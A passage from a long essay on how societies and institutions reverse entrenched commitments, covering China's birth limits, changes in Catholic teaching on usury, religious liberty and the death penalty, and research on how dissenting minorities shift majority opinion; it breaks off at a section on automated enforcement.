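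About 11 million couples qualified, but only 1.69 million had applied by August 2015. Births that year were lower than in 2014. In October the party announced that all couples could have two children, and the legislature changed the law in December. The limit rose to three in May 2021, and the government abolished the fines for exceeding it that summer.

The demographers had supplied the evidence, but the leaders' interests had also changed. The leaders, who in 1980 had worried about feeding and employing too many people, now worried about having too few workers. In September 2026 health officials promised cheaper childcare to raise the birth rate, according to Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026).

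### How many births the policy prevented

Chinese officials have long said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Such estimates usually assume that fertility would otherwise have stayed at its much higher earlier level. That is unlikely, because fertility fell in most developing countries as they grew richer.

In *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (2019), Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng compared China's fertility with that of a synthetic China built from other countries' data. They found that the milder limits of the 1970s had greatly reduced fertility, but that the one-child policy had no statistically significant further effect.

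Goodkind (2019) objects in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* that three quarters of the comparison for the one-child period comes from South Korea, which was developing exceptionally fast and whose birth rate fell unusually quickly. Taken literally, the model implies that China would have had 70 million *fewer* people without the one-child policy, which is hard to believe of a campaign that sterilized millions of women. Goodkind thinks birth rates would have rebounded after 1980 as collective farms broke up and parents again had to rely on their children in old age. He estimates that China's birth limits since 1970 have together reduced its population by more than half a billion. Critics answer that hardly any country has had a rebound as large as the one he assumes.

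They disagree partly because Goodkind includes the limits of the 1970s, while Gietel-Basten and colleagues try to isolate the effect of what came after. But even if Goodkind is right about the 1980s, fertility was so low by 2000 that the original argument for the policy no longer applied.

### Births after the reversal

Births did not recover after China ended the limits. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *National Economy Pushed Forward with Innovation-led and High-quality Development* (2026) reports 7.92 million births in 2025 and a population decline of 3.39 million. That was the fewest births since records began in the 1950s, down from 14.7 million in 2019, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026).

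The old policy is only partly responsible. Japan and South Korea also have very low birth rates, and neither imposed such limits. But the policy left China with fewer women of childbearing age. It also left an estimated 20 to 40 million surplus men, because many parents aborted girls. The business news outlet Yicai reports in *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026) that 111.5 boys were born for every 100 girls in 2025, compared with a normal range of 103 to 107.

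### Experts, evidence and leaders

In both countries, the critics who made progress had some protection, either from their value to the military or from posts at state universities. But protection does not make experts right, and the same prestige of weapons scientists that helped end Lysenkoism also helped Song impose the one-child policy. One difference is that the Soviet physicists supported biologists on a question of biology, while Song overrode people who knew more than he did about rural families.

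Critics also needed failures that officials could not explain away. Lysenko could answer each bad harvest with a new promise, but foreign laboratories were beyond his control, and their discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 made his theory look absurd even to nonbiologists. Chinese demographers could point to other Asian countries where birth rates had fallen without a one-child limit. People in a closed system can learn from neighboring countries' results if those countries have made different choices.

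New leaders can reverse a policy more easily because they don't have to admit a mistake of their own. Wang and colleagues blame part of China's delay on leaders who had made population control part of their claim to rule. But a change of leader helps only if the successor has different interests or listens to different people. Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin died, and the one-child policy outlasted four changes of party leader between 1981 and 2002. So far, every ruler has eventually died and been replaced, but AI systems that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes could make succession matter less.

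### Were closed systems slower?

Measured from the first organized appeal by experts, the Soviet and Chinese governments were no slower than democracies.

| Commitment | Experts' appeal | Reversal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ban on genetics | 1955 | 1964 | 9 years |
| English ban on sex between men | 1957 | 1967 | 10 years |
| One-child policy | 2004 | 2015 | 11 years |
| English blasphemy law | 1985 | 2008 | 23 years |
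| Harsher US sentences for crack cocaine | 1995 | Reduced in 2010, not ended | 31 years so far |

The starting dates make the delays in the closed systems look shorter than they were, because experts there could not organize any earlier. Soviet geneticists were disputing Lysenko's claims by the early 1930s, and Liang first proposed a two-child limit in 1979. Both delays exceed 30 years when counted from those dates. Five cases are too few to establish an average, and closed systems may have made other mistakes that no critic survived to describe.

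Once its leaders decide, a closed system can move quickly. The two-child rule took effect about nine weeks after the party announced it. China dropped most of its strict Covid controls even faster, within weeks in December 2022, after protests in several cities and mounting economic damage. This happened without a change of leader, even though Xi had closely identified himself with the controls. The government had not vaccinated enough old people or stocked enough medicine, and outside researchers estimate that more than a million people died in the wave that followed.

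## How the Catholic Church changes a teaching

A pope needs no legislature to change Catholic teaching, no court can overrule him, and he normally holds office for life. But he cannot blame a predecessor for a mistake as easily as a new party leader in Moscow or Beijing can. Catholics believe that God keeps the Church from serious error about faith and morals, so a pope who admits that earlier popes taught something false gives people a reason to doubt his own teaching.

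Popes and bishops have changed what they teach about lending at interest, religious freedom and the death penalty. Each time they presented the new teaching as consistent with the old.

### How binding a teaching is

Catholics call the Church's authority to teach the *magisterium*. The Church's most binding teachings are dogmas, which Catholics hold that God revealed, such as the resurrection of Jesus. A pope or a council of the world's bishops can define a dogma *infallibly*, which means that it can't be false. A pope last did this in 1950. Church authorities also treat a few other teachings as permanent, including the rule that only men can be priests. Most papal letters are less binding. The Church expects Catholics to accept what they teach, but the pope may be wrong. The Church can change rules of discipline, such as fasting days, at any time.

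Popes seldom specify how binding a document is, so theologians often argue about it later. When the Protestant historian Philip Schaff reprinted Pius IX's 1864 *Syllabus of Errors*, he wrote that Catholics now had to regard it as infallible. John Henry Newman, an English convert to Catholicism, argued in 1875 that it had no dogmatic force at all. Once a teaching has become hard to defend, theologians can therefore decide that it never had the highest authority.

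### Development and contradiction

Newman had also supplied the usual explanation of how doctrine can change. Catholics of his time held beliefs that the earliest Christians never mentioned. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845), he argued that believers come to understand an idea more fully as they meet new questions. He gave seven tests for telling a true development from a corruption. One is whether the change protects and clarifies earlier doctrine or contradicts it. According to First Things' *Religious Freedom*, the bishops of the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) endorsed Newman's insights.

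The American judge and historian John T. Noonan thought that moral teaching had changed more sharply than this. In *A Church That Can and Cannot Change*, Noonan (2005) examined slavery, usury, religious freedom and divorce. Swaner, reviewing the book, notes that Newman never considered moral teaching. By Swaner's summary, Noonan concluded that the Church had definitively changed its teaching on slavery, usury and religious freedom, and that Catholics now see the earlier teaching as erroneous.

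Cardinal Avery Dulles disagreed with Noonan in *Development or Reversal?*, published in First Things, arguing that the principles of social teaching stay the same while the rules that apply them vary with society. A third group, mostly traditionalists, agrees with Noonan that some new teachings contradict old ones, but concludes that the new ones are wrong. Both sides of that dispute can appeal to the theologian Germain Grisez, who wrote in *Christian Moral Principles* that simply contradicting an earlier teaching does not develop it.

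### Usury

Medieval theologians defined usury as any charge for a loan, however small. Thomas Aquinas, in a passage reprinted in the Medieval Sourcebook, reasoned that people use money by spending it, so a lender who is owed the money back cannot also charge for its use. Someone who lends a bottle of wine can ask for another bottle, but not also for a fee for drinking it. In 1311 the Council of Vienne declared that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin should be punished as a heretic.

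Theologians also recognized *extrinsic titles*, reasons for payment that lie outside the loan itself. Aquinas let lenders recover a loss that the loan caused them, but not profits they might have made elsewhere. Later theologians allowed compensation for lost profits, the risk of default, and late repayment. By the end of the sixteenth century nobody disputed these grounds, according to Catholic Answers' *Usury* (2019), which reprints an early twentieth-century article by the Jesuit Arthur Vermeersch. A merchant who lent 100 ducats instead of investing them in a voyage could now ask for 105 back, as long as the extra five replaced the profit he had given up.

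Some investors got the same result by combining three lawful contracts. Suppose an investor put 100 ducats into a partnership that he expected to earn 10 percent. He gave up 3 percent to insure his capital, then exchanged the remaining uncertain 7 percent for a guaranteed 5 percent. Together the contracts amounted to a loan at 5 percent. Pope Sixtus V condemned such arrangements in 1586, but many theologians went on defending them. Bankers had never waited for permission to charge interest. Andrew Dickson White, a historian hostile to the theologians, wrote in *From Leviticus to Political Economy* that Italian traders "simply overrode" the argument against interest rather than answering it.

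In 1745 Benedict XIV restated the ban on usury in *Vix pervenit*, writing of the lender that "any gain which exceeds the amount he gave is illicit and usurious". The ban applied even if the rate was low, the borrower was rich or the money went into a business. But he accepted that extrinsic titles, which are grounds separate from the loan itself, could justify an extra payment, and warned lenders only against assuming that they always had one.

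France legalized interest in 1789, and French priests then disagreed about whether to absolve people who charged it. From 1830, officials in Rome answered a series of questions by telling priests not to disturb these lenders, as long as the lenders were willing to obey any later decision. Rome never ruled against them. In 1836 the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal department, declared that *Vix pervenit*, which Benedict had addressed only to Italian bishops, applied to the whole Church. This formally extended the ban while priests were ceasing to enforce it. The French priest Morel observed in *La question economique* that the rulings permitting the new practice showed how far it had moved from the old one.

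Catholic Answers' *Interest* explains that lenders eventually no longer had to show a loss to justify charging interest, as long as the rate was moderate. The Church's 1917 legal code repeated that a loan by itself justifies no profit, but allowed lenders to charge the legal rate of interest. By then the Vatican was lending its own money at interest.

The defense of continuity works better for usury than for the other two changes. Vermeersch argued that medieval lenders had few other profitable uses for their money, whereas modern lenders nearly always give up such a use when they lend. On this view, economic change made a once-rare exception apply to almost every loan. Noonan himself had concluded in a 1957 book on usury that the core doctrine, which forbids profit on a loan without a just title, had not changed.

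Hardly any loan now breaks the Church's rule against usury, which has survived partly because the word changed its meaning. Benedict XIV expressly refused to excuse moderate interest, but Dulles later described the usury that the Church still condemns as unjust or exorbitant interest.

### Religious liberty

In the encyclical *Mirari vos* (1832), Gregory XVI called liberty of conscience for everyone an "absurd and erroneous proposition". Pius IX condemned 80 propositions in *The Papal Syllabus of Errors*, including the claims that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state and that some Catholic countries were right to let immigrants worship publicly in their own way. Leo XIII, in *Immortale Dei* (1885), cited Gregory's condemnation with approval.

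Meanwhile, Catholics in Belgium and the United States were benefiting from religious freedom. The French bishop Félix Dupanloup reconciled their situation with the *Syllabus* by distinguishing a *thesis*, the ideal of a Catholic state, from a *hypothesis*, what Catholics could accept where that ideal was not achievable. Non-Catholics saw a double standard, since Catholics seemed to demand freedom when they were a minority but privilege when they were the majority.

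John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, began publishing a different argument in 1945. He held that the nineteenth-century popes had been fighting European governments that claimed unlimited power over the Church, and that their condemnations did not apply to a constitutional state like the American one. In 1955, under pressure from the Vatican, his superiors stopped him from publishing on the subject. The Vatican left him out of the council's first session, but Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York brought him to Rome as an expert in 1963. He became one of the main drafters of the council's declaration on religious freedom.

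In the magazine America, Barry Hudock describes the final debate on the draft declaration on religious freedom, in September 1965. One Spanish bishop said the draft "perverts the doctrine taught for centuries". Cardinal Josef Beran of Prague, whom the Nazis and then the Communists had imprisoned, answered that the burning of Jan Hus and the forced conversion of Czech Protestants had damaged the Church in his country for centuries. Paul VI, who wanted a declaration, pressed for a preliminary vote, which the draft passed by 1,997 to 224.

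The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) recognizes a right to religious freedom. Some bishops feared that the declaration made all religions equal, so the drafters reassured them by adding that it "leaves untouched traditional Catholic doctrine" on the duty of people and societies toward the true religion. The final vote, on December 7, was 2,308 to 70.

An earlier draft of the declaration on religious freedom included a paragraph on the nineteenth-century popes. In an interview with Gaffney, in *Religious Liberty and Development of Doctrine*, Murray explained that the bishops had it removed, partly because it put all the blame on secular governments and none on the Church. They did not replace it with a better account. In the declaration, the bishops therefore claim to develop the teaching of recent popes without discussing the popes who seemed to have taught the opposite.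 In *Religious Freedom*, Murray admitted that the path from the *Syllabus* to the declaration "still remains to be explained by theologians". He thought that many opponents had objected less to religious freedom than to the idea that doctrine develops.

The bishops conceded that Christians had sometimes acted in ways "hardly in accord with the spirit of the Gospel", but insisted that the doctrine against forcing anyone into the faith "has always stood firm". That is true of conversion. However, Aquinas had also held that rulers could use force against heretics, who had already accepted the faith, and could even execute them.

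Dulles repeated Murray's point about the nineteenth-century popes and added that the council recognized only an immunity from coercion, not a right to hold false beliefs. The context supports his reading, since Pius IX took the proposition about immigrants from an 1852 speech against anticlerical laws in what is now Colombia. Similarly, Catholic Stand's *Does Vatican II’s Religious Freedom Contradict Pope Gregory XVI’s Mirari Vos?* suggests that Gregory left out qualifications that did not matter to his immediate dispute.

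Noonan still has the stronger case on what a state may do. Pius IX condemned praise for a law that let non-Catholic immigrants worship in public, but the council declared that every state must allow such worship unless it disturbs public order. The philosopher Thomas Pink argues that there is no conflict, because states had coerced heretics only on the Church's behalf and the council merely withdrew the Church's permission. But the bishops based the right on human dignity, which they believed people already had before 1965. Benedict XVI came close to admitting a reversal in 2005, when he said that the council had "reviewed or even corrected" some historical decisions while preserving the Church's true identity.

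### Capital punishment

The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, has had three versions of its passage on the death penalty.

| Version | When a state may execute | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | "In cases of extreme gravity", if bloodless means are not enough | The state must protect society and punish in proportion to the crime |
| 1997 | Only if nothing else can protect lives, which is "very rare, if not practically non-existent" | Modern states can hold dangerous people securely |
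| 2018 | Never: the penalty is "inadmissible" | It attacks human dignity, and modern prisons can protect the public |

The 1997 version of the Catechism followed an encyclical by John Paul II. It kept the principle that a state may execute people but left almost no cases in which it could. Francis removed the remaining exception in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018). In an accompanying *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018), Cardinal Luis Ladaria, who headed the Congregation, called the change an authentic development "not in contradiction with the prior teachings".

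Whether he was right depends on which reason matters most. If executions are wrong because prisons have improved, a government too poor to run a secure prison might still be allowed to execute someone. If they are wrong because they attack human dignity, no government may execute anyone, and medieval kings were wrong to do so too. Francis gave both reasons and avoided the phrase "intrinsically evil", which theologians use for acts that are always wrong. In 2024 the Vatican's doctrinal office said that the death penalty violates human dignity "regardless of the circumstances", which makes it harder to explain the change by better prisons alone.

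Traditionalist critics immediately called the revision illegitimate, as in Catholic Family News' *Capital Punishment Now Inadmissible* (2018). The year before, the philosopher Edward Feser and the political scientist Joseph Bessette had argued more carefully that no pope could declare the death penalty wrong in itself. They cited approval of executions in the Bible and Innocent III, who in the early thirteenth century required some returning heretics to affirm that a state could execute criminals without mortal sin. An essay in Public Discourse argues that much less changed, because the 2018 doctrine was already present in the 1992 and 1997 versions.

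If "inadmissible" means always and everywhere wrong, the critics are right that the teaching contradicts what popes and theologians had long held. To prove the new teaching mistaken, they would also have to show that the old permission was among the teachings no pope can change, and Catholic theologians disagree about that.

Leo XIV, elected in 2025, has kept Francis's wording. In *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he congratulated Illinois on fifteen years without the death penalty and supported campaigns to abolish it everywhere. He mentioned both human dignity and better prisons, and said his "recent predecessors" held the same view. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had announced that it would authorize firing squads for federal executions, according to *Pope Leo reiterates opposition to death penalty* (Marx, 2026). In May, Leo also opposed executing drug traffickers,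 according to *Pope Leo XIV's View on Death Penalty* (IBTimes UK).

### Practice before doctrine

Practice changed first and teaching followed, roughly as Noonan's chapter title "Out of Deeds Comes Law" describes. Bankers charged interest and American Catholics lived with Protestant neighbors while theologians looked for distinctions that would permit what people were already doing. Most of Western Europe had stopped executing people before Francis changed the Catechism, and Vatican City had dropped the death penalty from its own law in 1969. When officials revised or reinterpreted a text, they could present the change as one more step. Civil rights lawyers similarly prepared for *Brown* by winning narrower cases first, but the justices then openly rejected part of *Plessy*.

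A change is easier to accept when it comes without an admission of error. A bishop who revered Pius IX could vote for *Dignitatis Humanae* because the council presented it as leaving the traditional doctrine in place, and opposition fell from 224 votes to 70 within three months. Explicitly condemning Pius's *Syllabus* would surely have lost more bishops' votes.

The method is also slow. More than five centuries passed between the Council of Vienne and the replies of 1830, and 133 years between *Mirari vos* and *Dignitatis Humanae*. The delay affected people outside the Church too. Franco's Spain had committed itself to following Catholic doctrine and barred Protestants from worshipping publicly. It passed a law on religious liberty only in 1967, two years after the council. By silencing Murray, the Church also lost years of work on an argument its bishops later adopted.

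Catholics also do not know exactly what changed. In 2000 John Paul II asked God's forgiveness for Christians who had used intolerant methods in the service of truth, but he did not say that any pope had taught error. Marcel Lefebvre, a French archbishop, believed that the Second Vatican Council had broken with tradition. In 1988 he consecrated four bishops without the pope's permission, and the Vatican declared him excommunicated.

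Reinterpretation can also reverse a change. Francis's text relies partly on the security of modern prisons, so a later pope could argue that conditions had changed again and allow executions in rare cases. He would have to explain away the statements about human dignity, but earlier popes have done the same with older and more numerous texts.

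## How dissenting minorities change majority opinion

A society can regret a commitment only after somebody has rejected it while most people still approved of it. John Courtney Murray began arguing for religious freedom twenty years before the Catholic bishops agreed with him. William Stayton organized against Prohibition before it took effect, and Liang Zhongtang proposed a two-child limit a year before China announced the one-child policy.

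Although reversals nearly always start with dissenters, most unpopular opinions stay unpopular, and many deserve to.

### The Quakers and slavery

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote what Mueller's *Protest, 1688* calls the first organized protest against slavery in the Americas. They appealed to the Golden Rule and argued that people who think stealing is wrong should not buy stolen people. According to the transcription in *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, they also reminded their readers how much sailors feared being captured by Turkish ships and sold into slavery. They said that Christians who bought Africans were doing something worse.

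The local Quaker meeting sent the protest against slavery to a regional meeting, which found the matter "of too great a weight" and passed it to the yearly meeting, the highest Quaker body in the area. The yearly meeting declined to judge because the issue concerned so many other places. None of the meetings tried to refute the argument. The document was then lost until 1844, so it probably had little direct influence on later Quakers.

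After another protest in 1696, the yearly meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves, but it did not forbid slaveholding. Many of its leaders owned slaves. They also controlled what Quakers could publish, and over the next forty years they expelled several critics who printed attacks on slavery without permission. One of these critics, Benjamin Lay, ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice at the yearly meeting of 1738, splashing nearby slaveholders with what looked like blood.

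John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, was more patient. He visited Quaker slaveholders at home, told them privately why he thought they were wrong, and paid the slaves who had waited on him. He wrote an essay against slavery in 1746 but held it back until 1754, when the Quaker censors approved it. The historian Jean Soderlund found that by then far fewer of the yearly meeting's leaders owned slaves than in its early decades. In 1758 the yearly meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business and sent a committee, including Woolman, to visit owners. In 1776, 88 years after the Germantown protest, it told local meetings to expel anyone who refused to free their slaves.

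Persuasion was one cause, but much of the change came, as in the Supreme Court, when older leaders died and people with different views replaced them. Many Quakers also saw the frontier war that began in the 1750s as God's punishment for their sins, which made them readier to reform, and Woolman and his allies already had an argument ready. Quakers later took the cause to others, and made up nine of the twelve founders of the London committee that began the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787.

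### Mill's case for tolerating dissent

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument for letting people like Lay speak. An unpopular opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it claims to be infallible. Or it may be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, answering it reminds people of the reasons for their own opinion, which they would otherwise hold as a prejudice.

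Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and pointed out that rulers had put down religious reformers many times before Luther succeeded. He thought the advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can survive. This fits the Quakers well, since later critics of slavery reached the Germantown argument without having the document.

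Tolerance protects false opinions as well as true ones, and people rediscover both. Temperance campaigners and eugenicists both began as minorities who used their freedom to persuade others, and both got laws passed that later generations regretted. Mill was well aware of the danger from temperance campaigners, and in *On Liberty* he attacked the alcohol ban that Maine had passed in 1851.

Mill's reasoning suggests two arguments against censoring campaigns that may prove harmful. First, censors would probably have protected the wrong side. Many respected scientists supported eugenics in 1910, so officials might well have silenced its critics. Second, a society can tolerate a campaign without enacting what it demands. Mill would have let prohibitionists preach but opposed any law forcing other people to stop drinking. These are good reasons not to censor, but the harm from a mistaken law can't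 always be undone. Pauline Sabin was free to campaign against Prohibition, and Americans could drink legally again in 1933, but nobody could restore Carrie Buck's ability to have children after she was sterilized under a eugenics law.

### One hundred people in a square

Whether a few dissenters start a movement depends on how readily the people around them will join. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) illustrated this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

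If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person breaks a window, everybody else waits for a second rioter, and nothing more happens. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

More generally, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by time *t*. Then

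*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The average threshold says little about where that will be. If thresholds follow a bell curve around 25 with a standard deviation of 12, about 4 people in 100 end up rioting. If the standard deviation is 13, nearly everyone does, because a few more people have very low thresholds.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to a single missing person, because someone who joins on impulse can take that person's place.

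If the model is even roughly right, a country that keeps a commitment may contain almost as many opponents as one that drops it. The model also suggests that a movement needs moderates as much as firebrands. Lay was willing to speak out alone, but a cautious Quaker merchant would have wanted several respectable people to speak first.

### Why reversals take people by surprise

Nobody can see other people's thresholds, and many people also hide their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and Kuran (1989) uses it to explain revolutions. He argues that people who dislike their government hide their discontent while the opposition looks weak, so the government seems secure even to those who want it gone. Then some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few more people speak up, and their example encourages others. Afterwards the revolution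 looks inevitable, because people now talk openly about grievances they had hidden.

His article appeared a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. In a survey soon after, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and 5 percent said they had expected it.

In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran explains why it is hard to predict whether a protest will grow. The first person to protest cannot know whether a second will follow, and the second cannot know whether a third will. The Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi started the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire in December 2010. Others had done the same earlier without starting an uprising, but this time a video spread.

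A similar process can keep a moral rule in place without a dictator. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Telling a randomly chosen group the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from about 23 percent to 32 percent.

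The Saudi experiment is stronger evidence than the revolutions, because the researchers measured private opinion before anything changed. Without that measurement, one can explain almost any surprise afterwards by saying that people had been hiding their views. Preference falsification also cannot explain reversals like the repeal of Prohibition, where people openly changed their minds over a decade. And when people begin to speak openly, the resulting change can give others a reason to hide their views. Kuran cites Turkey, where resentment of enforced secularism helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power. He says secular Turks then had reason to hide what they thought.

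### Calling blue slides green

Psychologists had long studied how majorities make individuals conform. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a minority could influence a majority. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how Moscovici's team put four volunteers in a group with two actors and showed everyone blue slides. When both actors always called the slides green, the volunteers called them green 8.42 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent in groups without actors. When the actors said green only two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25 percent, too low to distinguish from no effect.

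Moscovici concluded that minorities get their influence from consistency, which convinces others that they have thought about the question and won't give in. But the effect was small. In a later version of the experiment, two actors who consistently called blue slides green got four volunteers to do the same about 10 percent of the time, while four actors got two volunteers to do so about 40 percent of the time.

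He also believed that minorities change what people privately think, while majorities mostly change what they say. After the 1969 experiment, volunteers took a separate test with colors between blue and green, and those who had heard the consistent minority called more of them green. The shift was larger among people who had not given in during the experiment. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, conceded that these people might simply have picked up the word "green". They asked volunteers what color they saw on a white screen after each slide, since green leaves a different afterimage from blue. The afterimages shifted when volunteers believed that few people saw green, but not when they believed that most did.

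That result has not held up. Other psychologists found that majorities produced the same shift, which seems to have occurred because people looked more closely at a slide that did contain some green light. A 1994 review of many experiments supported a weaker claim, that minorities influence private and indirect answers more than public ones, but it also found that majorities can change private opinions.

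A minority's consistency can backfire if it looks like a personal quirk. In experiments on issues such as pollution and military service, Gabriel Mugny found that minorities who softened some of their demands usually won more open agreement than those who insisted on everything. In another study, a minority lost all influence once volunteers learned that the task involved optical illusions, because the volunteers could assume that the minority was mistaken. Governments give the public a similar excuse to ignore dissidents when they call them insane or foreign agents.

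### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to change a group's convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, then changed partners. Every group soon settled on one name.

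At that point the researchers added actors who always used a different name. In the five groups where actors made up less than a quarter of the members, on average only 6 percent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where actors made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the others adopted it, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra actor was enough to change the outcome.

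A simple calculation helps explain why the change is so sudden. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners, which is close to the researchers' estimate, and switch to a new name once at least seven of those partners have used it. If 15 percent of partners use the new name, a person will reach that threshold by chance about 0.07 percent of the time. If 25 percent use it, the figure is about 1.4 percent, or roughly 20 times as often. Each person who switches then makes it more likely that others will. In the model, people with longer memories are harder to convert, so a larger minority is needed.

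Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to apply everywhere. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) collected results from many studies and found average tipping points of 24 percent in models and 27 percent in experiments and other real data, ranging from 10 to 43 percent. But it counted only cases in which a minority became a majority, so its averages do not show how often minorities of that size fail. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) adds that the threshold depends on who is connected to whom as well as on memory.

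Committed minorities can spread harmful conventions just as effectively as good ones. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* lists online bullying and public racism among the things a committed minority could make acceptable. Harmful conventions may even spread more easily. In an experiment described in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* (2026), people became much more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it, while seeing others obey it had little effect. However, breaking a rule is not always wrong, as in the case of people who hid escaped slaves.

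### From names to moral beliefs

The players in Centola's experiment did not care what the face was called. They wanted only to match their partners, so they lost nothing by switching names once enough others had. But a slaveholder who agreed with Woolman stood to lose much of his wealth, and he could keep that wealth without his neighbors' agreement.

Group loyalty makes change harder still. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* reports a similar coordination game run around the 2020 US elections. When the choices had neutral labels, groups moved to a new convention after the researchers changed the incentives. When the labels were partisan images, players kept disagreeing even though it cost them money. Change also depends on how many people must go first. In simulations summarized in VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, groups almost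 always abandoned a harmful norm if less than 35 percent of them had to go first, and almost never did if the required share was higher.

Research on whether groups can sway moral opinions is mixed. People sometimes follow a majority even on moral dilemmas, but *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* concludes that moral norms resist group pressure better than most other norms. This resistance helps protect good moral rules from passing fashions, but it also makes bad rules harder for critics to change.

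Two experiments from 2025 used questions that people had real opinions about. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 456 Chinese students about subjects such as the trade war with the United States and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Three times, each student saw five other people's answers and could revise their own. In every group of about 28, the researchers picked seven students with similar, unusual views. Normally these students drifted toward the majority and had almost no influence on it. When the software showed them mostly each other's answers, they held out longer and pulled the majority slightly toward them.

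The majority never adopted the dissenters' view, although dissenters made up a quarter of each group, as in Centola's successful trials. One likely reason is that these dissenters were ordinary students who could change their minds, whereas Centola's were actors told never to do so. Another is that nobody earned money by agreeing. When the software showed participants answers close to their own, the minority stayed more united but gradually lost influence over the others.

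*Entrepreneurs of sustainable identity in groups that value similarity or diversity* (Koudenburg, Jans and Jonker, 2025) studied discussion groups that included a committed vegan. The groups' attitudes and behavior shifted toward those of the vegans, although earlier research had suggested that vegans mostly annoy people. Discussing food with one friendly advocate is much more like Woolman's visits than naming faces is, though giving up meat is a far smaller sacrifice than freeing slaves.

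So reformers cannot rely on a quarter of the population being enough, and they do not always need that many. The American antislavery Liberty Party won only about 2 percent of the vote in 1844. Jehovah's Witnesses ended the compulsory flag salute by persuading six Supreme Court justices, and the Anti-Saloon League swung close elections with people who voted solely on the alcohol issue. A small minority can win if institutions give it leverage, but it may then have to defend its victory against a majority that never agreed.

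### What dissenters need

Dissenters need enough legal safety to keep making their case, since consistency takes time. The Quakers could expel Lay from their meetings but did not imprison him, and he went on criticizing them for another twenty years. Soviet police, by contrast, arrested Vavilov. Safety also matters because punishing the first few dissenters discourages people who might have joined them next. Gay men could seldom argue openly against the law that made sex between men a crime, because their testimony would be treated as a confession.

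Dissenting minorities also need a way to reach people who disagree with them. Benjamin Lay got around the Quaker censors because Benjamin Franklin, who was not a Quaker, agreed to print his antislavery book. A century later, the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed pamphlets to the South, and in July 1835 a mob in Charleston burned them. The postmaster general then let southern postmasters refuse to deliver such mail. Antislavery opinion kept growing in the North, but few white southerners heard the case against slavery from someone they trusted.

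An argument is more convincing when people can see the alternative working. Mill called for "experiments in living" for this reason. Quaker farmers who hired workers showed their neighbors that a farm could operate without slaves. Similarly, Yicheng, a Chinese county, showed that couples could be allowed two children without a surge in births. A national ban with no exceptions prevents such examples.

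Finally, someone with the power to change the rule must be able to change their mind. The Quakers decided by general agreement rather than by vote, which let slaveholders block action for decades. But members had to keep listening to each other, and by 1776 most of their leaders owned no slaves. In South Carolina, where slaveholders ran the legislature and their wealth in slaves was still growing, even many campaigners like Woolman would probably have achieved very little.

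Dissenters have sometimes succeeded without all of these conditions because they had allies in places their opponents could not reach. For example, missionaries told British congregations about the Jamaican revolt, and physicists sheltered Soviet geneticists.

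## Automated enforcement and laws that cannot be broken

Even a ban with no exceptions usually leaves some examples to learn from, because somebody breaks it. Americans went on drinking during Prohibition, and gay couples lived together in countries that could have jailed them. No government had enough police to stop everyone. Cameras and AI systems now make enforcement much cheaper, and some writers worry that a society able to enforce all its laws would lose one way of finding out which are mistakes.

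### The value of breaking the law

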